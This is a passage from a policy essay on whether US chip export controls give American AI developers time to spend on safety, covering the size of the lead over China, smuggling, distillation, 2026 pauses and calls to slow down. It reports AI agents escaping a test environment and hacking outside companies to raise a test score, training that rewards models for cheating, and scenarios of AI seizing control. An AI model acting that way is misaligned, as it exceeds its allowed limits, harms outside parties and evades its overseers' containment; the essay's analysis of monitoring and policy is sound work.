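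CAISI used the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, on a scale where a model succeeds half the time at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. It found that V4 had about the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

V4 seemed only two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement about the gap. V4 scored 97 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems, and GPT-5.5 scored 100. The difference was larger on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, where V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can't easily tune a model for a test they have never seen, so CAISI's larger gap is more believable than DeepSeek's. CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls, but it had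 committed to its tests before seeing the results.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, narrowed the US lead. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary score for K3 on Epoch AI's index and found a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The gap was about a month and a half on another popular index, which gives more weight to shorter coding tasks and to work as an agent. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), McGuire put China six to eight months behind. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that K3 scored 32.2 percent in a British and American government test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

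Some widely quoted figures suggest that Chinese models perform nearly as well as American ones, but a percentage difference in scores can't be converted into a lead in time. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 percent in June 2026, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index. When most models get nearly every question right, a gap of two or three points may represent many months of progress.

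Measuring the lead by looking backwards can also understate it just after a large American advance. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. scaling01 extended the trends of the two fastest Chinese developers and expected them to match it around the end of the year, nearly nine months later. American companies also have unreleased models, which none of these comparisons can include.

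In the formula, a seven-month gap corresponds to a compute ratio of about four when g is 12. Chinese developers therefore perform as if they had more than twice the compute that the tenfold ratio implies. Amodei's six months of safety work would use up nearly all of a seven-month lead.

### How Chinese developers stay close

This is partly because Chinese companies bought chips such as the A800 and H800 before the rules were extended to cover them in October 2023. Huawei also evaded the manufacturing rules. McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024, more than Huawei has had enough memory to use.

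China also gets chips through smuggling. In the largest known case, Anthropic noted, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced American chips to China. At $40,000 a chip, roughly the price of Nvidia's B300, that would buy about 60,000 chips at most. This is about 1 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026, but enough to train a leading model. In the Institute for Progress's projections, smuggling cuts the ratio of new American to Chinese compute from 31 to 10, which would shorten the US lead by about six months at g = 12.

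Chinese companies could also rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models this way in South-East Asia, according to Anthropic. The White House said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand. The US government did not restrict such rentals until November 2026.

Distillation helps in a different way, by reducing the compute a developer needs. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. These companies have a commercial interest in the accusation, and public evidence of the scale of distillation is fairly limited. In his July interview, McGuire pointed out that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. That may be a sign of distillation, but the model could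 also have picked up the habit from text written by Claude, which is common on the internet.

Better evidence came in November 2026, after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. Z.AI, one of China's leading developers, missed the planned release date of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But distillation can't replace all of training, and a developer still needs chips for the rest.

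Catching up is also easier than leading, because a follower knows that a result is possible and often roughly how the leader achieved it. scaling01 found that Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025 on the index that favours coding. Distillation was only one of the possible reasons scaling01 listed, along with the advantage of following, a focus on skills that well-known tests measure, and luck.

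### DeepSeek in early 2025

DeepSeek showed how much a capable team can do with limited hardware. It trained V3, released in December 2024, on H800 chips, and built its reasoning model R1 on V3. Critics who took R1 as proof that the controls had failed argued that compute mattered less than Washington thought, and that the controls had made Chinese engineers stronger competitors because scarcity forced them to become more efficient.

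Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1. Elon Musk's company xAI used nearly 90 times as many for Grok 3, which was released a month later and had almost the same score. This comparison supports the critics less than it first seems to, because it favors DeepSeek in two ways. R1 reasons step by step before it answers, which the version of Grok 3 in the comparison does not, and Grok 3 used an unusually large amount of compute for its score.

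Amodei thought DeepSeek had done good engineering but that its costs fit the existing trend. Training was getting cheaper for everyone, and he estimated that V3 was at least seven months behind comparable American models, so it should have cost less. A rough calculation supports his point about cost. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released 22 months before R1, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, matching GPT-4 in January 2025 would have taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than DeepSeek used. R1 was much better than GPT-4, but American developers had made the same improvement with reasoning models a few months earlier.

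R1 was nevertheless closer to the frontier than V3 had been. It scored 139 on Epoch AI's index, between OpenAI's o1-mini (137) and o1 (143). When R1 came out, o1-mini was four months old and o1 was one month old. China, with a tenth of the compute, had therefore come within one to four months of the leader, at least for a while.

The gap then widened. In July 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3 reached 145, about four months after Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached a similar score. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored slightly lower than Qwen3 when it came out in December, which put DeepSeek about eight months behind. The company blamed a lack of compute. McGuire notes that it repeatedly called this its biggest constraint, including in the V3.2 technical paper. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's chips but failed to complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it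 went back to Nvidia's.

DeepSeek's record in 2025 fits Amodei's view better than the view that compute had stopped mattering. There is also little reason to think scarcity made Chinese developers more inventive. Astral Codex Ten points out that researchers in both countries were already trying as hard as they could to save compute, because efficient methods are valuable however many chips a developer has.

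### How much of the lead comes from the controls?

American developers were ahead before the controls could have had much effect. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, five months after the first rule, and Nvidia kept selling the H800 to China until that October. The United States also had the leading chip designer and large cloud companies with money to spend. Talent is a less likely explanation. McGuire considers China equal or superior in research talent, data and electricity, and Anthropic calls the talent at Chinese laboratories world-class.

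The effect of capital is harder to separate from that of the controls. Anthropic lists American revenue and financing as a separate advantage and says Chinese laboratories lack the money to compete. McGuire argues instead that Chinese cloud companies spend little on data centres mainly because they can't get the chips to put in them. Both explanations are probably partly true, since a company with few chips also earns less from AI and has less to invest.

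By a rough calculation, the controls account for about half of the lead that compute alone would give. Before they took effect, China accounted for 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue. If Chinese companies had kept buying that share of its AI chips and American companies had bought the rest, the ratio would now be three or four instead of ten. At g = 12, the lead would be five to seven months instead of 11. The controls' share could be larger, because many of Nvidia's other customers are outside the United States, or smaller, because Beijing might have restricted American chips anyway.

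Beijing blocked imports of the H20 for a time, and Tom's Hardware reports that it told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. Some of China's chip shortage is therefore Beijing's own choice. McGuire thinks the refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, but a government that wanted its companies to depend on domestic suppliers would do the same thing.

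The most direct evidence that the controls delay Chinese models comes from November 2026, when new restrictions on overseas data centres took effect. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The restrictions could also push GLM-5.5 into 2027. Tencent said that month that its next model would be late, and EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) quotes an analyst who attributes the slowdown to American chip controls. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap with US models could grow to as much as nine months.

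These are early reports, partly from anonymous sources, about models that don't exist yet. They also don't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the companies' own defences against distillation. But they are what we would expect if access to American chips had been keeping the gap small, and they suggest that the controls of 2022 to 2024 gained the United States less time than they could have because renting the chips remained legal.

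### Did the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Critics argue that any lead from the controls is temporary, because they push China to build its own industry. There is good evidence that the controls have helped Huawei find customers. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, describes China as a captive market for Huawei, partly because of American restrictions. Chinese suppliers now hold 41 percent of the country's AI server market (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*). Analysts at Bernstein expect Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market to fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent in the coming years.

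More customers could also help Huawei improve its products. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI companies constantly find its weaknesses and help to fix them. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei, since a shortage of chips gives them a strong reason to get the most out of each one. This has only just begun, and Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them. In late November, Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) cited experts who said that the latest restrictions would limit access to chips in the short term and add to Beijing's incentive to develop its own.

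But Beijing had plenty of incentive before 2022. Anthropic points out that China launched its Made in China 2025 programme and its national chip investment fund years before the controls. It also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that buying American chips would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. It is hard to know how much of Huawei's growth would have happened anyway, because the government was already subsidising the industry and steering buyers towards it.

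The controls also cover the equipment and memory that China's chip industry needs, and these restrictions have slowed it. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and its best process fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. McGuire found that Huawei's chips for 2026 were less powerful than its best chip of 2025. When he wrote, Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and he expected the ratio to reach seventeen by late 2027.

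Chinese memory production is growing quickly from a low base. CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, might increase its production of high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Nvidia would then have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei could get domestically, down from 73 times. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia's chips to improve so much by then that Huawei's output would still be about 1 percent of Nvidia's. Even under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

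The controls have probably increased demand for Chinese chips while limiting how good they can be and how many China can make. Through 2030 the limits seem to matter more than the added demand. After that the balance is much less certain, because China may have its own advanced lithography machines, and Huawei plans to get around its dependence on them by stacking layers of circuits. To someone who expects dangerous AI systems before 2030, a lead now matters much more than a stronger Chinese chip industry in the following decade. But if those systems arrive in the late 2030s, that stronger industry could shorten the US lead by more than the controls have lengthened it.

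## Has the lead been spent on caution?

A lead of four to eight months is short, but a careful developer could still use part of it for safety. In 2026 several American companies delayed models or training for safety reasons, and the US government forced two of the delays. Most of the delays lasted only weeks. The companies and officials attributed them to what the models had done or could do, not to having a lead over China.

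### The delays so far

One of the longest known safety delays came before the chip controls could have had an effect. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. No other company had released a comparable model, so waiting carried little commercial risk. This fits the idea that a company with a comfortable lead can be careful, but OpenAI's lead did not come from restrictions on China.

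The best example from 2026 of using the lead for caution is Anthropic's decision in April not to release Mythos Preview to the public. Goldstein (2026) reports in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the model could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks that people had thought highly secure. The lead over China made the delay more useful, because withholding the model would have protected hardly anyone if a Chinese company had already published one with the same abilities. But Anthropic kept developing, and by mid-June customers were using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

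The Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, citing national security concerns it did not define. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended the models entirely for several weeks to comply. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributed both interventions to fears about cyberattacks. An administration that cared only about speed would hardly have done this. Still, restricting who can use finished models does little about loss of control and doesn't stop a company from building the next one.

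Two pauses in training come closer to what the time-buying argument requires. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, one of them during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes both companies as responding to agents that had acted against instructions.

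Two weeks is about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead, and OpenAI stopped only part of its training. The lead may have made the decision easier. But a company whose agents have just hacked an outside firm has good reasons to stop for two weeks even without a lead, so these pauses are weak evidence that a lead makes companies more cautious.

### The nearest rival is usually American

A company's safety framework is its published policy on which safeguards a model needs before the company develops or releases it. Anthropic's framework used to include a promise to pause training until adequate safeguards were ready. Coinlive reported that the company had dropped that promise. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that such a commitment was meaningless if competitors carried on. In the new version, from February 2026, Anthropic made a narrower promise to delay development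 if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

That company policy is close to the time-buying argument, but the lead it refers to is over every competitor. The promise would no longer apply if OpenAI had a strong model, however far behind China was.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a clause about rivals too. The April 2025 version lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are fairly demanding. The clause covers both American and Chinese rivals, so chip controls can make it less likely that a Chinese release will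 trigger it but have no effect on a release by Google or xAI.

People inside the companies describe the race mainly as one between American firms. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Karpf, writing from outside the industry in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), blamed the race on competition for market share and investors' money, and noted that Anthropic was winning and preparing to go public. A company in that position has a commercial reason to keep its lead over OpenAI, and the seven-month lag of Chinese models gives it no obvious reason to give up any of that lead.

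In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith calls the strategy of using up an advantage "burning a lead". The strategy is attractive because a cautious developer can pursue it alone, but it provides only as much time as the developer has gained. If everyone races to build a lead to burn later, each may gain little.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the others do. Carlsmith thinks this may be too pessimistic. If the danger is large enough, a developer that expects its rivals to wait would also prefer to wait, because rushing would endanger the developer itself. Developers would then need to trust each other to wait, and a law that binds them all could solve that problem. He is comparatively optimistic about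 such laws within one country, where a regulator can tell developers to stop or go without building any AI itself. Whether the United States would use a lead to slow down therefore depends heavily on whether Washington is willing to regulate.

### China as an argument against regulation

Opponents of a slowdown often cite China. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause, saying China would not stop either, Axios reported. He said that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter. The administration had already resisted a licensing agency for AI because it didn't want to hold back American companies in the race.

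On Bessent's view, the United States would not use even a two-year lead to proceed more cautiously, so the chip controls would have no value as a way of gaining time.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated in 2025 what it would cost to comply with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mostly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they find. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already ran such tests, at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for OpenAI to do the same work. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most a thousandth to that cost.

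People at AI companies told Alexander that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of 1 percent of training costs. He added perhaps another 1 percent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If the United States can train a model ten times as large as China's best, a 2 percent increase in costs reduces that to about 9.8 times as large (10 ÷ 1.02).

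The table converts this into time using the earlier formula, assuming effective compute grows 12-fold a year. The middle rows cover Alexander's worry that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that there might be ten such rules. The last row uses the projection he cites for large chip sales to China.

| Change | US–China compute ratio | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Training costs rise 2 percent | 9.8 | 3 days |
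| Training costs rise 10 percent | 9.1 | 2 weeks |
| Training costs double | 5 | 3 months |
| Large chip sales to China | 2 | 8 months |

The first result hardly depends on the growth rate. Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, and even if it is worth two, the rules would shorten the lead by less than a week. He is right that it is inconsistent to reject SB 53 for helping China while supporting large chip exports. He also argues that some rules could help the United States stay ahead. For example, SB 53 makes developers disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle.

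The estimate is much less reliable for rules that make companies wait. A financial cost shortens the lead only a little because the lead grows with the logarithm of compute, but a delay can shorten it by the full length of the delay. At the same growth rate, a month in which a company can't develop its next model shortens the lead as much as a 23 percent rise in training costs. A month of testing that runs alongside development shortens it far less. Alexander's figure of 1 percent includes some delay, but it comes from informal conversations, and the rules he was assessing did not let a regulator stop anything.

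By 2026 some proposals were far more demanding. In August the forecasting group AI Futures Project suggested that once AI can fully automate software engineering, companies should have to use 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. The group assumed that the safety research would speed up development as much as another 5 percent of computing power would. If a company had previously used half its computing power for development, this would be a fivefold cut, from 50 percent to an effective 10 percent, and would eventually shorten the lead by as much as the large chip sales in the table.

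Alexander's reply answers one objection to modest safety rules, but it does not support the time-buying argument, because a rule that shortens the lead by three days also provides almost no extra time.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Anthropic made the first of that year's calls on 4 June, in a report on AI systems that build their successors. It wanted the world to be able to slow or pause development, but warned that rivals would race ahead if one company stopped (Philstar, 2026). Anthropic wrote that a real pause would need several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped. Goldstein observed that Anthropic never mentioned China when discussing how to manage this, though he considered China perhaps the greatest obstacle.

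In the same month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei credited export controls with much of the American lead. He thought anything stricter than compulsory testing and a power to block unsafe models could wait until AI became more dangerous.

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures a day later, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. On the first evening, 546 of the signatories counted were from Anthropic. They made up almost a tenth of its staff, compared with about 3 percent of staff at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google.

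The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and did not suggest that the American lead had already given them room to do so. Dean Ball, who leads long-term strategy work at OpenAI and signed the statement, thought the United States and China would be enough to start with.

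In June Amodei had been content to prepare for stricter measures, but on 12 September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. One of his reasons was the speed of progress since the summer. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, endorsed the essay within an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed the same day.

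This time the argument did rely on the American lead. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down by themselves only as far as their lead over authoritarian governments, chiefly China's, allows, and that Chinese projects will overtake them if they slow further. For a longer slowdown, he wanted the United States and other countries to seek coordination with those governments, which he admitted would be difficult. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that he also wanted the American government to help the companies coordinate with each other.

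It is uncertain how long the United States could pause without losing its lead. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, puts the lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Chinese companies make much of their progress by distilling American models and using American methods, and after a while a pause would leave them little new to copy. If a six-month lead took twelve months to close, each month of pausing would shorten it by half a month, so the United States could stop for six months and still be three months ahead. The earlier estimate allowed for a shorter pause, because in it copying let the rival gain a month and a half for every month of delay. Which estimate is closer to the truth depends on how much Chinese developers could still learn from models already on sale, and on whether they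 could keep improving without American research.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He also challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, the calls were an attempt to capture the regulators or influence the election. His challenge is a reasonable test of whether the companies mean it, but it ignores their main difficulty, which is that each can slow down without losing ground only if the others do too. An OpenAI employee who signed the July statement pointed out that an agreement between competitors may break antitrust law.

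By early December the practical changes were modest. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to give outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops so that they could watch safety practices from inside the companies. Altman had said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and describes voluntary steps by Anthropic. Congress, however, had passed no law requiring the companies to wait together. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores, a critic of the industry, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

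OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it called a "generational leap", nine days before Altman endorsed the slowdown. The only large government measure that affected the lead that autumn was the restriction on Chinese companies' overseas data centres, which lengthens the lead but uses none of it for caution. So far, events fit Mowshowitz's expectation in July that developers would not often be willing to use up their whole lead.

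### How much risk could a few months remove?

Carlsmith gives no figure for a delay of a few months. Drawing on work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he explains that the value of a delay depends on how fast the risk falls during it, as well as how high the risk is at the start. If the chance of disaster is 99 percent and six months of research would leave it at 99 percent, the six months are wasted. Carlsmith expects the first stretch of a delay to be the most productive, because researchers would make the easiest improvements first.

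In an illustrative scenario from AI Futures Project, AI at full speed would take a year and a half to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at almost everything, and there would be a 75 percent chance that AI systems irreversibly take control. The group imagines that strict regulation could lower that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. If the regulation delayed this progress by about a year, and half the benefit came in the first six months of delay, those six months would remove about 17 percentage points, or just under a quarter of the total risk.

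Few people put the risk as high as 75 percent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Cutting a 10 percent risk by the same proportion would lower it by about 2.3 points. On Carlsmith's figures, a six-month delay is worth its downsides if it lowers the risk by at least 0.05 to 0.5 points, and 2.3 points is well above that range. If the risk were only 1 percent, the reduction would be about 0.2 points, and the case for the delay would depend on whether one counts the people who would die while waiting for the benefits of AI.

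These calculations probably overstate the benefit of a simple delay. In the group's example, regulators make companies show that each step is safe, withdraw models that misbehave and use safer designs even if they are less efficient. A company that only stopped training for six months would do none of this. AI Futures Project also wants most of the slowdown to come late, when AI systems are capable enough to do much of the safety research themselves. A country that uses up its lead early may have none left by then, although slowing down early could give companies time to protect their models from theft before they become more dangerous.

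The pauses of 2026 give some idea of what companies do with extra time. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI added monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the teams can't resolve the problem in that time, the system pauses the activity. Anthropic built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment. Anthropic also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, and had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

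These measures make a repeat of the same incidents less likely, which is a real gain from a few weeks. But they mostly contain misbehaving agents and do not reduce the agents' tendency to misbehave. Both companies traced part of the problem to training by trial and error, which can reward a model for cheating, and this cause is harder to fix. Pachocki wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a nonprofit on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step but told Fortune that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

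## Do the controls make a race more dangerous or an agreement harder?

Even if the chip controls gain six months and American companies use that time well, the controls could leave the world less safe by making Beijing more hostile or spoiling an agreement to slow down together. The sixth premise of the time-buying argument is that this added risk is smaller than the risk the safety work removes.

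An agreement could reduce the risk of extinction far more than a pause. In Carlsmith's illustration, an agreement not to rush cuts that risk by 40 points, from 50 percent to 10. A six-month delay that removed just under a quarter of the risk, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, would cut it by about 11 points. If there is only a one-in-five chance that the United States would use its lead for such a delay, the expected reduction is about 2.3 points. Controls that lowered the chance of an agreement by six percentage points would then do about as much harm as good (0.06 × 40 = 2.4). These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out the other benefits of a lead. Someone who thinks Beijing and Washington will never agree to slow down can ignore this harm.

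### Hostility and trust

Sullivan's stated aim of keeping the largest possible lead gave Chinese leaders good reason to think the United States wanted to hold China back no matter how careful its developers were. Critics worry that this policy creates the race it is meant to win. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the story of a US–China race for global dominance largely "a fiction", promoted almost entirely in the West. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and on this view the real one is between American companies.

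*Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) likens the fear of losing to China to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many American politicians wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken their country. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that arms-race language has encouraged deregulation in the United States. Both criticize how Americans talk about China, and a government could restrict chips without talking that way. But American officials often defend both chip controls and light regulation by saying that the country has to beat China.

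Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing was already competing. In 2017, five years before the first chip rule, China's government announced a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

The controls have provoked retaliation. The day after the December 2024 rule, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. Bresnick (2026) writes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that Beijing's later controls on rare earths "spooked" Washington into a softer technology policy. Replacing even part of China's mineral supply will take the United States many years and hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence*. This is an escalation over trade. It is much harder to show that the controls made Chinese leaders want superintelligence more or care less about safety,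 because tariffs and the dispute over Taiwan were also worsening relations at the time.

Researchers can lose trust in each other too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. Researchers who can't meet find it harder to share what they learn about dangerous behaviour in models, or to judge whether the other side's safety tests are honest. But the chip rules haven't ended contact. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, began in October 2023, the same month as the second chip rule. The scientists met in Beijing in March 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025.

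### A rival that is slightly behind

A country that falls behind may skip safety precautions to catch up. The model by Armstrong and colleagues shows when this is the better choice. Suppose the leader works at a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up is 0.2 behind, and enmity is 0.5. The runner-up can win only by dropping its safety level to just under 0.4, which gives it an expected payoff of about 0.4. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3, so it does better by lowering its safety level.

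If export controls widen the gap to 0.4 and the leader's safety level stays at 0.6, the runner-up would have to drop its own to just under 0.2 to win, so it does better to let the leader win. But if the controls also raise enmity to 0.8, the runner-up's payoff from losing falls to 0.12, and it again does better to cut safety and win.

In this model, a rival close behind is more dangerous than one far behind, unless the effort to push it back makes it much more hostile. China, which lags by four to eight months, looks more like a close rival, which is an argument for either tighter controls or better relations. There is little direct evidence that a shortage of chips has made Chinese developers less careful. Few of them publish safety tests, but that could have many causes. The shortage may do harm in another way, by giving companies without enough chips to serve many customers a reason to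 publish their models' parameters and let others run them.

If the American lead grew very large, Chinese leaders might believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI, and attack while they still could. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the American government could reduce the risk of such a preventive war by showing that it would limit its own development or use of powerful AI. It argues that restraint would be in America's interest, because even a war with a somewhat weaker rival would probably be extremely damaging. A country that visibly uses part of its lead for caution would be less frightening than one that uses all of it to get further ahead. Chip controls are therefore safer when combined with the pause that the time-buying argument calls for than they are alone.

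### Trading restrictions for restraint

Some people think the controls make an agreement more likely, because they give the United States something to trade. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib proposed such a bargain in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), a few weeks after the heads of the leading American companies called for a slowdown. They argue that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that an equal slowdown would keep it a few months behind for as long as the deal lasted.

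They propose that the United States be ready to threaten "throttling", which for AI would mean restricting the chips, rented computing power and equipment that Chinese developers need. The United States would offer to hold back these restrictions if China agreed to pace its development, and American developers would have to slow down as well. If China refused, the restrictions would make it fall further behind.

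An invented example shows how the threat is supposed to work. Suppose Beijing values finishing first at 100 and finishing second in an unrestrained race at 20. If it has a 30 percent chance of finishing first, racing is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44. Beijing therefore refuses a deal worth 35 that would keep it in second place but make the world safer. If throttling cuts its chance of finishing first to 5 percent, racing is worth only 24, and the same deal becomes the better option. The United States could get the same result without a threat by making the deal worth more than 44, for instance by offering chips or a route to equality.

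For the controls to work as leverage, Beijing would have to believe that Washington will keep them if China refuses an agreement and relax them if it accepts one. If Washington restricts chips whatever China does, China gains nothing by agreeing, and if Washington relaxes the restrictions for other reasons, China can wait. The last two American administrations have each made one of these mistakes. Sullivan told The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation". Under President Trump they became negotiable, but in talks about trade. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that Trump won a trade truce from Xi in October 2025 without offering chips, and six weeks later allowed H200 sales, apparently getting nothing from China in return.

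The threatened cut-off would also work slowly. If China doubled its computing power every year entirely with American chips, a one-year cut-off would leave it with half the computing power it would otherwise have had. With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, that loss would set China back by about three months, and a two-year cut-off would set it back by nearly seven. Restrictions on rented chips work faster, because a cloud provider can cut off computing power that a developer is already using.

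Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) doubts that chips give Washington lasting power over Chinese AI, though it says fairly little about bargaining with China. It notes that smuggling through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore is reportedly widespread, and that developers can improve models with better methods instead of more chips. It also argues that success increasingly depends on wide use of AI, for which smaller models are often good enough.

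The argument about smuggling is strong, since a buyer who can get chips elsewhere has less to fear from a ban. The argument about methods is weaker, because even the efficient DeepSeek complained that it had too little compute. Wide use of small models matters for economic competition, but much less for an agreement about the most powerful models.

Chatham House's criticism of American inconsistency may matter more for Goldstein and Salib's plan. The Trump administration scrapped the Biden administration's worldwide chip rule and relaxed controls on the H200 while Congress was trying to tighten them. Allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan found it hard to plan around these changes, and a threat to cut off China's supply would be much weaker without the Dutch and Taiwanese. Chatham House wants governments to add other restrictions, including limits on training compute and checks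 on who uses powerful models through the cloud. These would also give negotiators more to trade than chips alone.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommends combining talks on specific subjects with maximum pressure, on the grounds that Beijing has little willingness to make strong commitments on AI safety or to keep them. Pressure might get China to sign an agreement, but the United States would still need a way to verify that China was complying.

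### Counting the chips

Inspectors can track chips much more easily than new training methods, which a developer can keep secret. A leading training run needs many chips, and few companies make the best ones. Inspectors could begin with the sales records and ask each buyer to account for its purchases. If a country had bought a million chips and could show only 900,000, the missing 100,000 would be enough for a secret training run.

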